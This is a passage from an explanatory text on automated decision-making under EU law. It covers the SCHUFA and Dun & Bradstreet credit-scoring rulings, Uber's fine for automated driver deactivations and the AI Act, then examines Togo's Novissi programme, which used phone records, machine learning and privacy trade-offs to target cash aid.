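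Fraud totals don't count the people who withhold information or avoid services once other offices can read their files, such as an immigrant who stays away from the doctor after hearing that Medicaid has passed on her address.

### A firm's own customer files

A phone company that wants to predict which customers will leave also combines records, such as bills, data use and notes from customer service calls. In the EU it must comply with the GDPR, but it needs no special statute and does not have to show an identifiable danger first.

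A company usually knows only what it has learned from its own dealings with a customer, and the customer can switch to a competitor. A federal employee can resign, but OPM also keeps files on retirees and unsuccessful applicants.

These differences shrink when a firm is very large. Germany's competition authority ruled in 2019 that Facebook could not combine its users' data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other websites without the users' voluntary consent. In July 2023, five months after the Hessendata ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company's dominance matters in deciding whether people consented freely, and that users must be able to refuse such processing without giving up the service altogether.

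Pooled government records can also include company data. The phone traffic data in Hessendata originally came from phone companies, which had collected it from their customers' calls.

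## Credit scores and Uber drivers: the same rights applied to firms

The EU's GDPR binds firms as well as public bodies. Article 8 of the European Convention, on which the SyRI claimants relied, binds only states, so nobody can take a bank to court under it. The largest GDPR penalties have fallen on firms. The Dutch data protection authority fined the country's tax authorities 2.75 million euros over the childcare benefit risk model, and in August 2026 it fined Uber 825 million euros for letting software block drivers' accounts.

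### What Article 22 forbids

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, people have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online loan application as an example. The rule probably doesn't cover a phone company's decision to leave a customer off its list for a discount, because missing a discount matters much less.

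An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must also contain suitable safeguards. The preamble lists monitoring for fraud and tax evasion among the things such a law may cover, so the rule does not stop governments from automating these checks if parliament agrees.

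The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a firm could have an employee approve every refusal without reviewing it. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities therefore require the employee to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Another gap appears when one company calculates the score and another acts on it, because each can say that the other made the decision.

### When a credit score is already a decision

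The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, addressed the second gap. SCHUFA is a German company that sells businesses estimates of how likely people are to pay their debts. It assigns each person to a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, named in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but would not reveal which facts it had counted or how it weighted them, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice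 whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The judges considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision, a term they read broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, as the score was. Third, it must significantly affect the person. Here they relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse loans to applicants with low scores in almost all cases. The score is therefore itself an automated decision when the scoring firm's client "draws strongly" on it.

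The judges also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would have made no decision. The bank would have to explain its refusal but generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the applicant couldn't get the explanation they were entitled to. Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duty to comply with Article 22 now falls on the credit agency as well as the lender.

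The judges set no percentage, so it is unclear how strongly a client must rely on the score. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply to each of two banks. The first refuses 980 of them. The second also looks at payslips and savings, and refuses 600. The first bank's decisions rest almost entirely on the score, but the second bank is a harder case. SCHUFA's legal position therefore depends on how its clients use its scores, which it may not know in detail.

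The judges held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so SCHUFA needed one of the exceptions. The contract exception fits credit agencies poorly because they usually have no contract with the people they score. SCHUFA therefore had to rely on a German statute on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that the statute was adequate, partly because it regulates the use of scores and not their production. The EU's judges left that question to the Wiesbaden court, and if that court finds the statute inadequate, SCHUFA has been breaking Article 22.

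The same reasoning should apply to a contractor that scores benefit claimants for a welfare office, if officials nearly always follow the score. The judges in The Hague left open whether a SyRI risk report was a fully automated decision, and they would probably find it harder to avoid the question now. The answer would depend largely on how often the labour inspectorate's analysts dropped a household that the model had flagged.

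### What a firm has to explain

The dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025) began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not afford it. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more than it already had.

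In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the credit agency had not explained enough. The agency had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic facts "equal weighting", and had sent her a score showing very good credit, which made the refusal hard to understand. The ruling was final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had complied, even though the agency had supplied nothing new. CK sued again, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice.

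They held that people have a right to an explanation of how an automated decision was made and why it had the result it did, because without one they could hardly use their right to contest the decision. A complex formula does not count as an explanation, and nor does a detailed account of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

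Suppose an operator requires 60 points. An applicant has 52, made up of 20 for her age, 12 for how long she has lived at her address and 20 for her payment record. The agency could tell her that three more years at the same address would have added 10 points and got her the contract. She would learn what counted against her without learning the whole formula, and she could correct the agency if it had the wrong moving date.

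A court-appointed expert in Vienna had wanted the agency to disclose much more, including the formula and a list of scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The list would help her check whether the agency was telling the truth, but it would contain other people's data. The EU's judges ruled that a firm wanting to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that generally let firms refuse access requests to protect trade secrets was therefore invalid.

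The Dutch state had refused to show SyRI's model even to the judges, so in that respect the rule for credit agencies is now stricter than the state's own practice was. The ruling also applies to public bodies that make automated decisions, but the GDPR allows parliaments, though not firms, to restrict the right of access for purposes such as taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

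### Uber's blocked drivers

The case against Uber began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained on behalf of French drivers to CNIL, the French data protection authority. Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so CNIL passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, and worked with it on the investigation. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports 171 complainants and gives the period as 2018 to 2022.

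Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers it suspected of fraud. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily at first and permanently if the ratings stayed low. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority treated these as automated decisions because no human took part in them and they significantly affected drivers, who cannot take rides or earn money through Uber while their accounts are blocked. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as saying that drivers "were deactivated without warning".

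Uber has stopped the practices. It has also appealed, so a court may still reduce or annul the fine. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber calls the fine disproportionate and says its policies include human reviews. That does not necessarily contradict the authority, because it examined a period that ended in 2022. The fine is the second largest under the GDPR, after Meta's 1.2 billion euros. The maximum is 4% of worldwide annual turnover, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* calculates that Uber's fine is about 46% of its maximum. None of the money goes to the drivers, who would have to claim compensation separately.

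The threshold formula may explain why a firm blocks people so readily. Suppose that stopping a fraud saves the platform 500 euros, blocking an account costs it 5, and an honest driver who is blocked for a week loses 700. A platform that ignores the driver's loss should block anyone whose chance of fraud is above 5/500, or 1%. If it counts the loss, the threshold rises to (5 + 700) / (500 + 700), or 59%. A platform with plenty of drivers can send another car, so it has less reason to count this loss than a bank has to avoid annoying its cardholders, who can take their business elsewhere.

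### What firms may rely on and governments may not

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only some decisions, but any use of personal data needs a lawful basis under Article 6, which treats firms and public bodies differently.

| Lawful basis | Firm | Public body carrying out its tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes, if people can freely refuse | Rarely, because people who need a state service can seldom refuse |
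| Contract | Yes, if it needs the data for the contract | Rarely, since a benefit or a tax bill is not a contract |
| Legal obligation | Yes, as when a bank must check for money laundering | Yes |
| Public task laid down in law | Only if the law gives it such a task | Yes, the usual basis |
| Legitimate interests | Yes, unless the person's interests outweigh the firm's | No |

The last row matters most. A phone company that wants to score its customers for retention offers can decide for itself, without prior permission, that it has a legitimate interest, that it needs the data and that customers' interests don't outweigh its own. A welfare office cannot do this, because parliament has to give it the task. This is why campaigners could challenge the laws that authorised SyRI and Hessendata, while challenges to SCHUFA and Uber began with complaints from individuals.

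A firm can misjudge the balance between its own interests and people's rights, as another case against SCHUFA showed. In Germany, people who have gone through insolvency can have their remaining debts cancelled, and a public register records this for six months. SCHUFA copied the entries and kept them for three years. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the longer storage was unlawful (*The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices*, 2023). People whose debts have been cancelled need that fresh start when looking for a flat or a bank account, and this outweighed lenders' interest in knowing about the old debts.

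The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, so a court that restricts a firm has to weigh one right against another, whereas a government department has no such right. But firms face heavier fines. Each EU country may decide whether its regulator can fine public bodies at all, and Germany largely exempts them. A fine on a tax office would come out of taxpayers' money, and may do less to change the office's conduct than a judgment that strikes down the law it relies on.

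### The AI Act

The GDPR mostly helps people after a decision has been made about them, while the EU's AI Act regulates systems before anyone uses them. The Act sets requirements for "high-risk" uses and bans a few practices.

The EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since 2 February 2025. The ban covers systems that rate people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what they did. The European Commission first proposed the ban only for public authorities, but the final act applies to firms too. A lender may still judge applicants by how they repaid earlier loans. A city that moved families down the housing list because of unpaid parking fines and complaints from neighbours could be breaking the law, and so could a private landlord who bought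 such a rating.

For some high-risk uses, an organisation must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must set out whom the system will affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do this for nearly all their high-risk uses. Other firms must do it only for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance.

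| Use of an AI system | High-risk? | Rights assessment required? |
|---|---|---|
| A public authority decides who gets, keeps or repays a benefit | Yes | Yes |
| A lender estimates whether someone will repay | Yes | Yes |
| A bank looks for financial fraud | Exempt from the credit-scoring category | No |
| A platform evaluates or dismisses workers | Yes | No, if it is an ordinary private firm |
| A tax office chooses whom to audit | Probably not | No |
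| A phone company chooses whom to offer a discount | No | No |

The platform row is odd because a firm like Uber would not have to assess drivers' rights in this way, even though a driver can lose an income as easily as an applicant can be refused a loan. The tax row is doubtful because the act's preamble excludes tax authorities' administrative work from the law enforcement category. A European equivalent of the IRS's audit selection might therefore face few of these rules, even if it produced the same racial gap.

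The rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment passed that July postponed them. The new date for the uses in the table is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Someone refused a loan in the meantime can still use the GDPR to demand an explanation, but nobody has to show beforehand that the scoring system meets the new requirements.

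The amendment may also make some systems fairer. To find out whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, an organisation needs to know or estimate people's ethnicity, which the GDPR normally forbids it to process. The original act made an exception for suppliers of high-risk systems. The new version extends this exception, under strict conditions, to organisations that use such systems and to other AI systems. One stated reason is biased tools for assessing applications for public permits.

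### What firms object to

The usual complaint about these rights is their cost. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the EU's digital laws, including the GDPR, which it said would save 5 billion euros by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). That is about 11 euros for each person in the EU, and the figure covers much more than automated decisions.

The cost of Article 22 itself depends on how many people ask for a review. Suppose the platform in the earlier example blocks 100 drivers, 70 of them honest, and all 100 ask for a review. At 20 euros each, the reviews cost 2,000 euros. If reviewers clear only half of the honest drivers in time to save their week's income, those drivers keep 24,500 euros. The platform pays for reviews that benefit the drivers, which is a good reason to require them by law.

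Lenders can argue that people make worse decisions than models, and the American bail studies and Amsterdam's caseworkers give this some support. An accurate score can also help people whom a cruder rule would turn away, such as those without a permanent job. But Article 22 does not require a person to decide every application when one of the exceptions applies. Suppose a lender approves 8,000 loans automatically and refuses 2,000, and 200 of those refused ask for a review that costs 20 euros. Reviewers approve 50 of them. Five of these default, at a loss of 800 euros each, while the other 45 earn the lender 100 euros each. The lender makes 500 euros on the new loans and spends 4,000 on reviews, so the right to a review costs it about 44 cents for each of the 8,000 loans approved automatically. The cost would be higher if reviewers relied only on instinct. They are most useful when they have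 information the model lacked, such as a new job or a debt that belongs to someone with the same name.

Firms have a stronger case for trade secrecy than the Dutch state had, since a rival could copy a good scoring model and put its developer out of business. Customers who pooled enough explanations might also reconstruct a simple points system. But a court can keep the formula confidential and still release the part that concerns the applicant. Lenders in the United States have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and credit scoring is still a thriving business there.

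Barczentewicz (2026) writes in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that regulators' "maximalist readings" of data protection law made reform necessary, and that member states' changes to the Commission's package would give regulators even more power to interpret that law. The two credit cases don't fit this description well. Hesse's commissioner rejected OQ's complaint, and the city of Vienna refused to enforce CK's ruling. Both women then won a broader reading of their rights from judges.

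The Commission's proposal would have let firms automate decisions about contracts even when a person could make them. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early draft by the member states that dropped this change. Svenskt Näringsliv, which represents Swedish employers, argues in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

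*Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work, and without such requests they would find it harder to challenge a deactivation.

The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must now negotiate with the European Parliament. Two weeks earlier, the camps in Parliament were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). Until the member states and Parliament agree on a new text, Article 22 applies as the judges interpreted it in OQ's case.

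## Togo: phone company data used to pay cash aid

A government and a firm can also use the same records for one purpose. During the pandemic, the government of Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, used records from its two mobile phone companies to choose poor people for emergency cash. The programme was called Novissi, which means "solidarity" in the Ewe language. It is a useful case for examining shared value, where a firm and society both gain from the same activity. It also raises the question of how much personal data an aid programme needs, because the model used to choose recipients scored millions of people who never received any money.

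### A payment system built in ten days

Informal workers, such as street vendors, taxi drivers and hairdressers, make up about 90% of Togo's workforce, and the lockdowns of spring 2020 hit them hard. The government had no list of households and their living conditions (a social registry), but it did have a register of 3.6 million voters who had stated their home area and occupation. *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti, 2021) describes how a small team at the digital ministry built a working platform in ten days. People dialled a short code on any phone and entered numbers from their voter card. If they qualified, the money went to their mobile money account, which is run by the phone company. Women received 12,250 CFA francs a month (about 22 dollars) and men 10,500. On the first day, 3.9 million attempts to register crashed the platform.

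The first phase paid about half a million informal workers, mostly around the capital, Lomé. In autumn 2020 the government extended the aid to rural areas with money from GiveDirectly, a cash-aid charity. It wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative districts, and could afford to pay 29% of those who registered. Its original rule, which favoured informal workers, would have done worse than random selection at finding the poorest people, according to *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022). The researchers who designed the replacement rule wrote the study, which appeared in *Nature*.

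### From phone records to a payment

Choosing the cantons required no personal data. The researchers used public estimates of wealth for squares 2.4 kilometres wide. A model trained on household surveys in neighbouring countries had produced these estimates from satellite images. The researchers averaged the estimates across each canton, giving more weight to squares with more people.

To choose people within the cantons, they first had to learn how phone use differs between poorer and richer people. In September 2020 the national statistics institute phoned people whose phone records suggested they lived in the eligible cantons, and obtained 8,915 usable interviews. Measuring a household's consumption takes hours, so the interviewers asked about the home and its possessions instead. A formula known as a proxy means test used 12 of these facts to estimate daily consumption. In an earlier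 face-to-face survey, the formula explained 48% of the variation in consumption.

The phone companies supplied records from March to September 2020. These showed who called or texted whom, when, for how long and through which cell tower, along with mobile data use and mobile money payments. They did not include what people said or wrote. For each subscriber the researchers calculated up to about a thousand measures, such as the number of contacts, the places visited and the average mobile money balance.

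A machine-learning model then identified the patterns that went with low consumption among the people interviewed, and estimated the consumption of every subscriber in the country. When someone with a voter card from an eligible canton registered, the platform paid them at once if their estimated consumption was low enough. Payments ran for five months, according to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021).

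### How many poor people the model found

Aiken and her co-authors tested the model against other ways of choosing. They simulated giving grants to 29% of the people in a survey and measured the share of the poorest 29% that each method missed, known as the exclusion error. They did this for the rural programme, using the 2020 phone interviews, and for a hypothetical national programme, using the face-to-face survey of 2018 and 2019.

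| How the government chooses | Poor people missed, rural programme | Poor people missed, national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Informal workers first (the original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures first | 61% | 55% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Proxy means test for every household | not tested | 37% |

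The study's best-known result is that phone records cut exclusion errors, the share of poor people missed, by 4% to 21% in relative terms compared with targeting by area. The error rate fell from 52% to 50% in the national simulation and from 67% to 53% among rural subscribers. Of the 290 poor people among 1,000 rural subscribers, the phone method would reach 136, compared with 113 when choosing by prefecture and 96 by canton. In the national simulation, phone records would reach only about six more poor people per 1,000 than choosing by canton.

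A full social registry would have done much better. Phone records raised exclusion errors by 9% to 35% compared with methods that need one. The 37% in the table makes the registry look somewhat better than it would be in practice, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey, whereas real registries go out of date. Phone models go out of date too. When the researchers used a model and phone records that were about 18 months old, the share of grants reaching the poor fell by 10% to 14%, which wiped out most of the gain over targeting by area.

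More than half of the rural grants would have gone to people outside the poorest 29%. This error was less serious than it sounds, because most of these recipients were poor too, since about three quarters of the people interviewed lived on less than 1.90 dollars a day.

Most voters in the eligible cantons never registered, so the model could not select them. Of every 100, about 40 tried to register and 29 succeeded, after four attempts on average. Among poor people who registered, the model selected about 61%. If poor people registered at the average rate, only about 18 of every 100 poor voters would have been paid. The true share was probably lower, because 27% of the SIM cards registered in the first two months had no recent calls or texts from which to calculate a score.

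### What later studies and programmes added

In a randomised trial, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues found that the cash transfers improved recipients' food security, mental health and view of their own economic position. They also tried to measure these gains from phone records alone, but could not. Their study, *Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces*, first appeared in 2023 and was published in a journal in 2025.

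This weakens one hope in the *Nature* article, that a model might spot people whose living standards had just fallen. A study of four countries, published in May 2026, points the same way. Calls and texts reveal more about lasting wealth than about changeable conditions such as hunger, according to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, an overview by a network of researchers who study poverty. Phone records are much less likely to identify people ruined by a flood than people who were already poor before it.

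*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on cost. It compares three methods of identifying poor households in southern Bangladesh, where GiveDirectly gave about 300 dollars each to 22,000 households. A proxy means test was the most accurate, followed by phone records and then meetings at which neighbours named the poorest households. The researchers repeated the analysis with data from Togo and concluded that phone records do the most good when a programme has little money for each household it screens. They estimate that this could apply to up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

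Novissi's designers planned to spend about 4 million dollars on 154,000 registered people in the program's rural phase, or 26 dollars each. J-PAL puts the cost of a household survey at 10 to 50 dollars. At those rates, surveying everyone would have cost between 1.5 million and 7.7 million dollars, and the higher figure is nearly twice the whole budget.

GiveDirectly has since used similar methods elsewhere. In a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, a city in Malawi, it reached 12,800 households in three and a half months instead of nine and cut operating costs by 40%, according to J-PAL. These figures don't show whether the money reached the right people.

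Togo launched a national cash programme for more than 700,000 households in December 2025. Togo First's *After Lomé Launch, Togo Expands Cash Transfers Nationwide* (2025) reports that the programme pays each household 25,000 CFA francs through the two phone companies. Togo First's *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households* (2025) gives a budget of 3.5 billion francs, which would cover only 140,000 payments of that size.

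### Who gained and who paid

The phone companies gained customers from Novissi, which J-PAL credits with more than 170,000 new mobile money accounts, a 7% increase nationally. In return, the companies connected their payment systems to the government's platform, helped buy larger servers and handed over their records. They benefit from the new accounts only if people keep using them after the aid stops.

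Novissi gave the ministry a way to pay people without meeting them, and had reached about 820,000 people by March 2021. The researchers gained data and a method that other countries have since adopted. GiveDirectly and the Togolese state funded the grants.

By Porter and Kramer's definition, the shared value is the cheaper delivery and the new accounts, which benefited both the companies and the recipients, and not the grants, which redistribute money. The Togo program is a better example of shared value than the phone company's retention discounts, which mostly moved money between a firm and its customers.

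People without phones gained least. In rural areas, 71% of men but only 33% of women owned a phone in 2018 and 2019. Aiken and her co-authors found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and that targeting by area produced larger gaps between groups than the model did. But they checked only households with a phone in use, so the result does not cover women who had none.

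The researchers saw records from 5.8 million phone numbers, covering everyone with a phone, while the rural phase paid 138,500 people, or about one for every 42 numbers. They replaced the numbers with codes and kept the data on secure university servers, though they acknowledge that others can often identify some people in such data. They asked the people they interviewed for consent before linking their answers to their phone records, but other subscribers had no such choice. The registration screen that Debenedetti reproduces asked applicants to share "personal information" for Novissi, without mentioning call records. By the time rural applicants registered, the phone companies had already supplied the data.

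The government could have asked for consent first and scored only the people who applied. It would then have scored about 177,000 people in the first two months instead of nearly 6 million phone numbers, although the researchers would still have needed some records to choose whom to interview. Applicants would have waited longer for an answer. Their consent would also have been weak, as it usually is for state benefits, but people who wanted nothing from the programme would have been left out.

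Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, asked 32 people in rural Togo what they wanted to keep private. Most worried about what people close to them might find out. Neighbours might shame them for being poor or envy them for doing well, and a husband or wife might take their money. Few minded the government having their information, because it was far away and might help. A 60-year-old man disagreed, saying that anyone with a phone has "nowhere to hide". Of the 13 people asked about using phone records to find the poorest, all approved as long as the results were accurate. Many participants at first took the interviewers for staff of Novissi, the cash aid programme, which may partly explain these favourable answers.

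The experts whom Kahn and her co-authors cite worry more about the state, and about data collected for aid being used for other purposes. Kohli and Blumenstock (2024), in *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy*, studied a Nigerian lender that already uses similar records to decide who gets a loan of about 10 dollars. A company that can estimate who is poor for a ministry could also use the estimate to refuse credit, unless purpose limitation prevents it.

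### Whether the government needed individual records

International law requires limits on privacy to be necessary and proportionate even in an emergency, and the judges in the SyRI case required the same. In the national simulation, less intrusive methods did about as well as phone records. Giving grants to farm workers first missed slightly fewer poor people, and choosing by canton missed slightly more. Prioritising farm workers required only people's occupations, which voters had already given the state. In the rural programme, phone records clearly outperformed both methods, so the case for using them was much stronger there.

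The difference arises because location is a good predictor of poverty across Togo, where about 59% of rural people and 26.5% of urban people are poor, according to J-PAL's *Mobile Phone Data Compared to Household Surveys*. It is a much weaker predictor within a group of cantons chosen because they are all poor.

In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Ben Jacobsen and Nitin Kohli set out a general theory of the choice between individual-level and area-level aid. Individual-level aid goes to the people ranked neediest, while area-level aid goes to everyone in the districts ranked poorest until the money runs out. Like Shirali's earlier model, theirs favours area-level aid when budgets are small and inequality between areas is high. They find it is also more efficient when data is expensive, most people are badly off and individual need is hard to predict.

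Suppose two districts of 1,000 people each have 800 poor people between them, and a grant costs 50 dollars. An agency can give grants at random in the poorer district, or spend 5,000 dollars on data and score everyone. If it uses the scores, 75% of its grants go to poor people when it gives 300 grants, and 70% when it gives 900.

| Budget | Poor people in each district | Poor people reached by area | Poor people reached by individual score |
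|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 600 and 200 | 240 (400 grants) | 225 (300 grants) |
| $20,000 | 450 and 350 | 180 (400 grants) | 225 (300 grants) |
| $50,000 | 600 and 200 | 600 (1,000 grants) | 630 (900 grants) |

Area-level aid does better only in the first row, where the budget is small and the districts differ a lot. If the data were free, scoring would always do better. The main economic argument for phone records is that once a model exists, scoring another person costs almost nothing.

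For programmes that predict need from other data, Jacobsen and Kohli give a condition under which area-level aid comes out ahead in a large population, provided the model is as good as the data allow:

(*k* / *σ*) × (1 − *G*) × *w* ≤ 1/2.

Here *k* is the share of people the agency can help, *σ* is the typical error of even the best model, *G* measures inequality between areas and is zero when they are all alike, and *w* is the share of people who are not in need. The condition can mislead because it compares worst-case guarantees, not the results an agency should expect. For example, with 29% helped, 71% not in need, an error of 0.43 and no inequality between areas, the left side is 0.48, so the condition holds. But if the areas are all alike, choosing between them is no better than a lottery, which a model with any skill should beat.

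The results of the Togolese simulations also conflict with the theory about budgets. Targeting by area came closest to matching targeting by phone records when the national programme could help a large share of people rather than a small one. This may be partly because the simulations gave every method the same number of grants and ignored the cost of data. An agency would therefore do better to compare the methods on its own survey data than to rely on the formula.

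### Hiding one person in the data

A government can protect people's privacy and still use their data. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that changing one person's record would hardly change what an algorithm produces. Computer scientists usually achieve it by adding random noise. Suppose 312 people in a village of 1,000 are poor, and the ministry adds a small random number and publishes 309. A neighbour who knows the circumstances of everyone except one resident, Afi, still cannot tell whether she is poor, because a true count of 311 would have produced 309 almost as often. The ministry still learns that about 31% of the village is poor, which is enough for area-level aid.

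Privacy is harder to protect in this way when aid goes to individuals. If changing Afi's record hardly changed the result, her grant could not depend on whether she was poor. Jacobsen and Kohli therefore use a looser version in which each person learns only their own result. Afi's record can change her own result but must hardly affect anyone else's. Under this rule, the loss from protecting privacy becomes negligible in large programmes, and the strength of the protection makes little difference to whether an agency should choose areas or individuals.

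This protects people from anyone who studies the results, such as the neighbours whom Togolese villagers feared, but the agency still sees the records. Kohli and Blumenstock tested a stricter arrangement, in which the phone company adds the noise before handing over any data. On the Novissi data, ordinary differential privacy would have caused a national programme to miss about 115,000 more poor people. Their version, which blurs the differences between similar people but keeps those between very different ones, would have missed only about 2,000 more. But it gives less protection against an attacker trying to tell likely facts about a person from unlikely ones, scoring 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary version.

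Giving aid to a whole area protects privacy in a way that adding noise to data cannot, because when everyone in a village receives a grant, receiving one reveals nothing about anybody's poverty.

### Poor people in richer districts

The strongest objection to area-level aid is that it leaves out poor people who live in richer areas. In the first row of the example, area-level aid reaches 15 more poor people than scoring does, but none of the 200 in the richer district. Scoring would reach about 56 of them if it worked equally well in both districts. Area-level aid would therefore treat two equally poor people differently because of their address, which is hard to reconcile with the state's duty of equal treatment.

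Evidence from other programmes is mixed. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which targeting help at individuals at risk of eviction worked much better than targeting neighbourhoods. They also cite work on schools in Wisconsin, where a warning system could deliver much of its value without predicting each pupil's risk.

Targeting smaller areas might reduce the problem. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* examines this approach, and Nigeria has used such maps to send emergency cash to a million people. But in rural Togo, choosing by canton missed more poor people than choosing by the much larger prefecture, probably in part because the satellite estimates for cantons were less reliable.

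A government could also combine the two methods, as Novissi did when it used satellite images to choose cantons and phone records to choose people within them. Or it could pay everyone in the poorest villages and score only people elsewhere who apply. This would give poor people in richer districts a chance of getting aid without requiring data from everybody.

The equal-treatment argument also applies to phone records. Novissi's rural rules leave out a poor woman without a phone, just as area-level aid leaves out a poor man in the wrong district. Togo had a reasonable case for using phone records in its poorest cantons because it faced an emergency with no registry and little time. It had a much weaker case for scoring the whole country, and the case for repeating the exercise weakens further once a government has had time to build a registry and ask people for their data.
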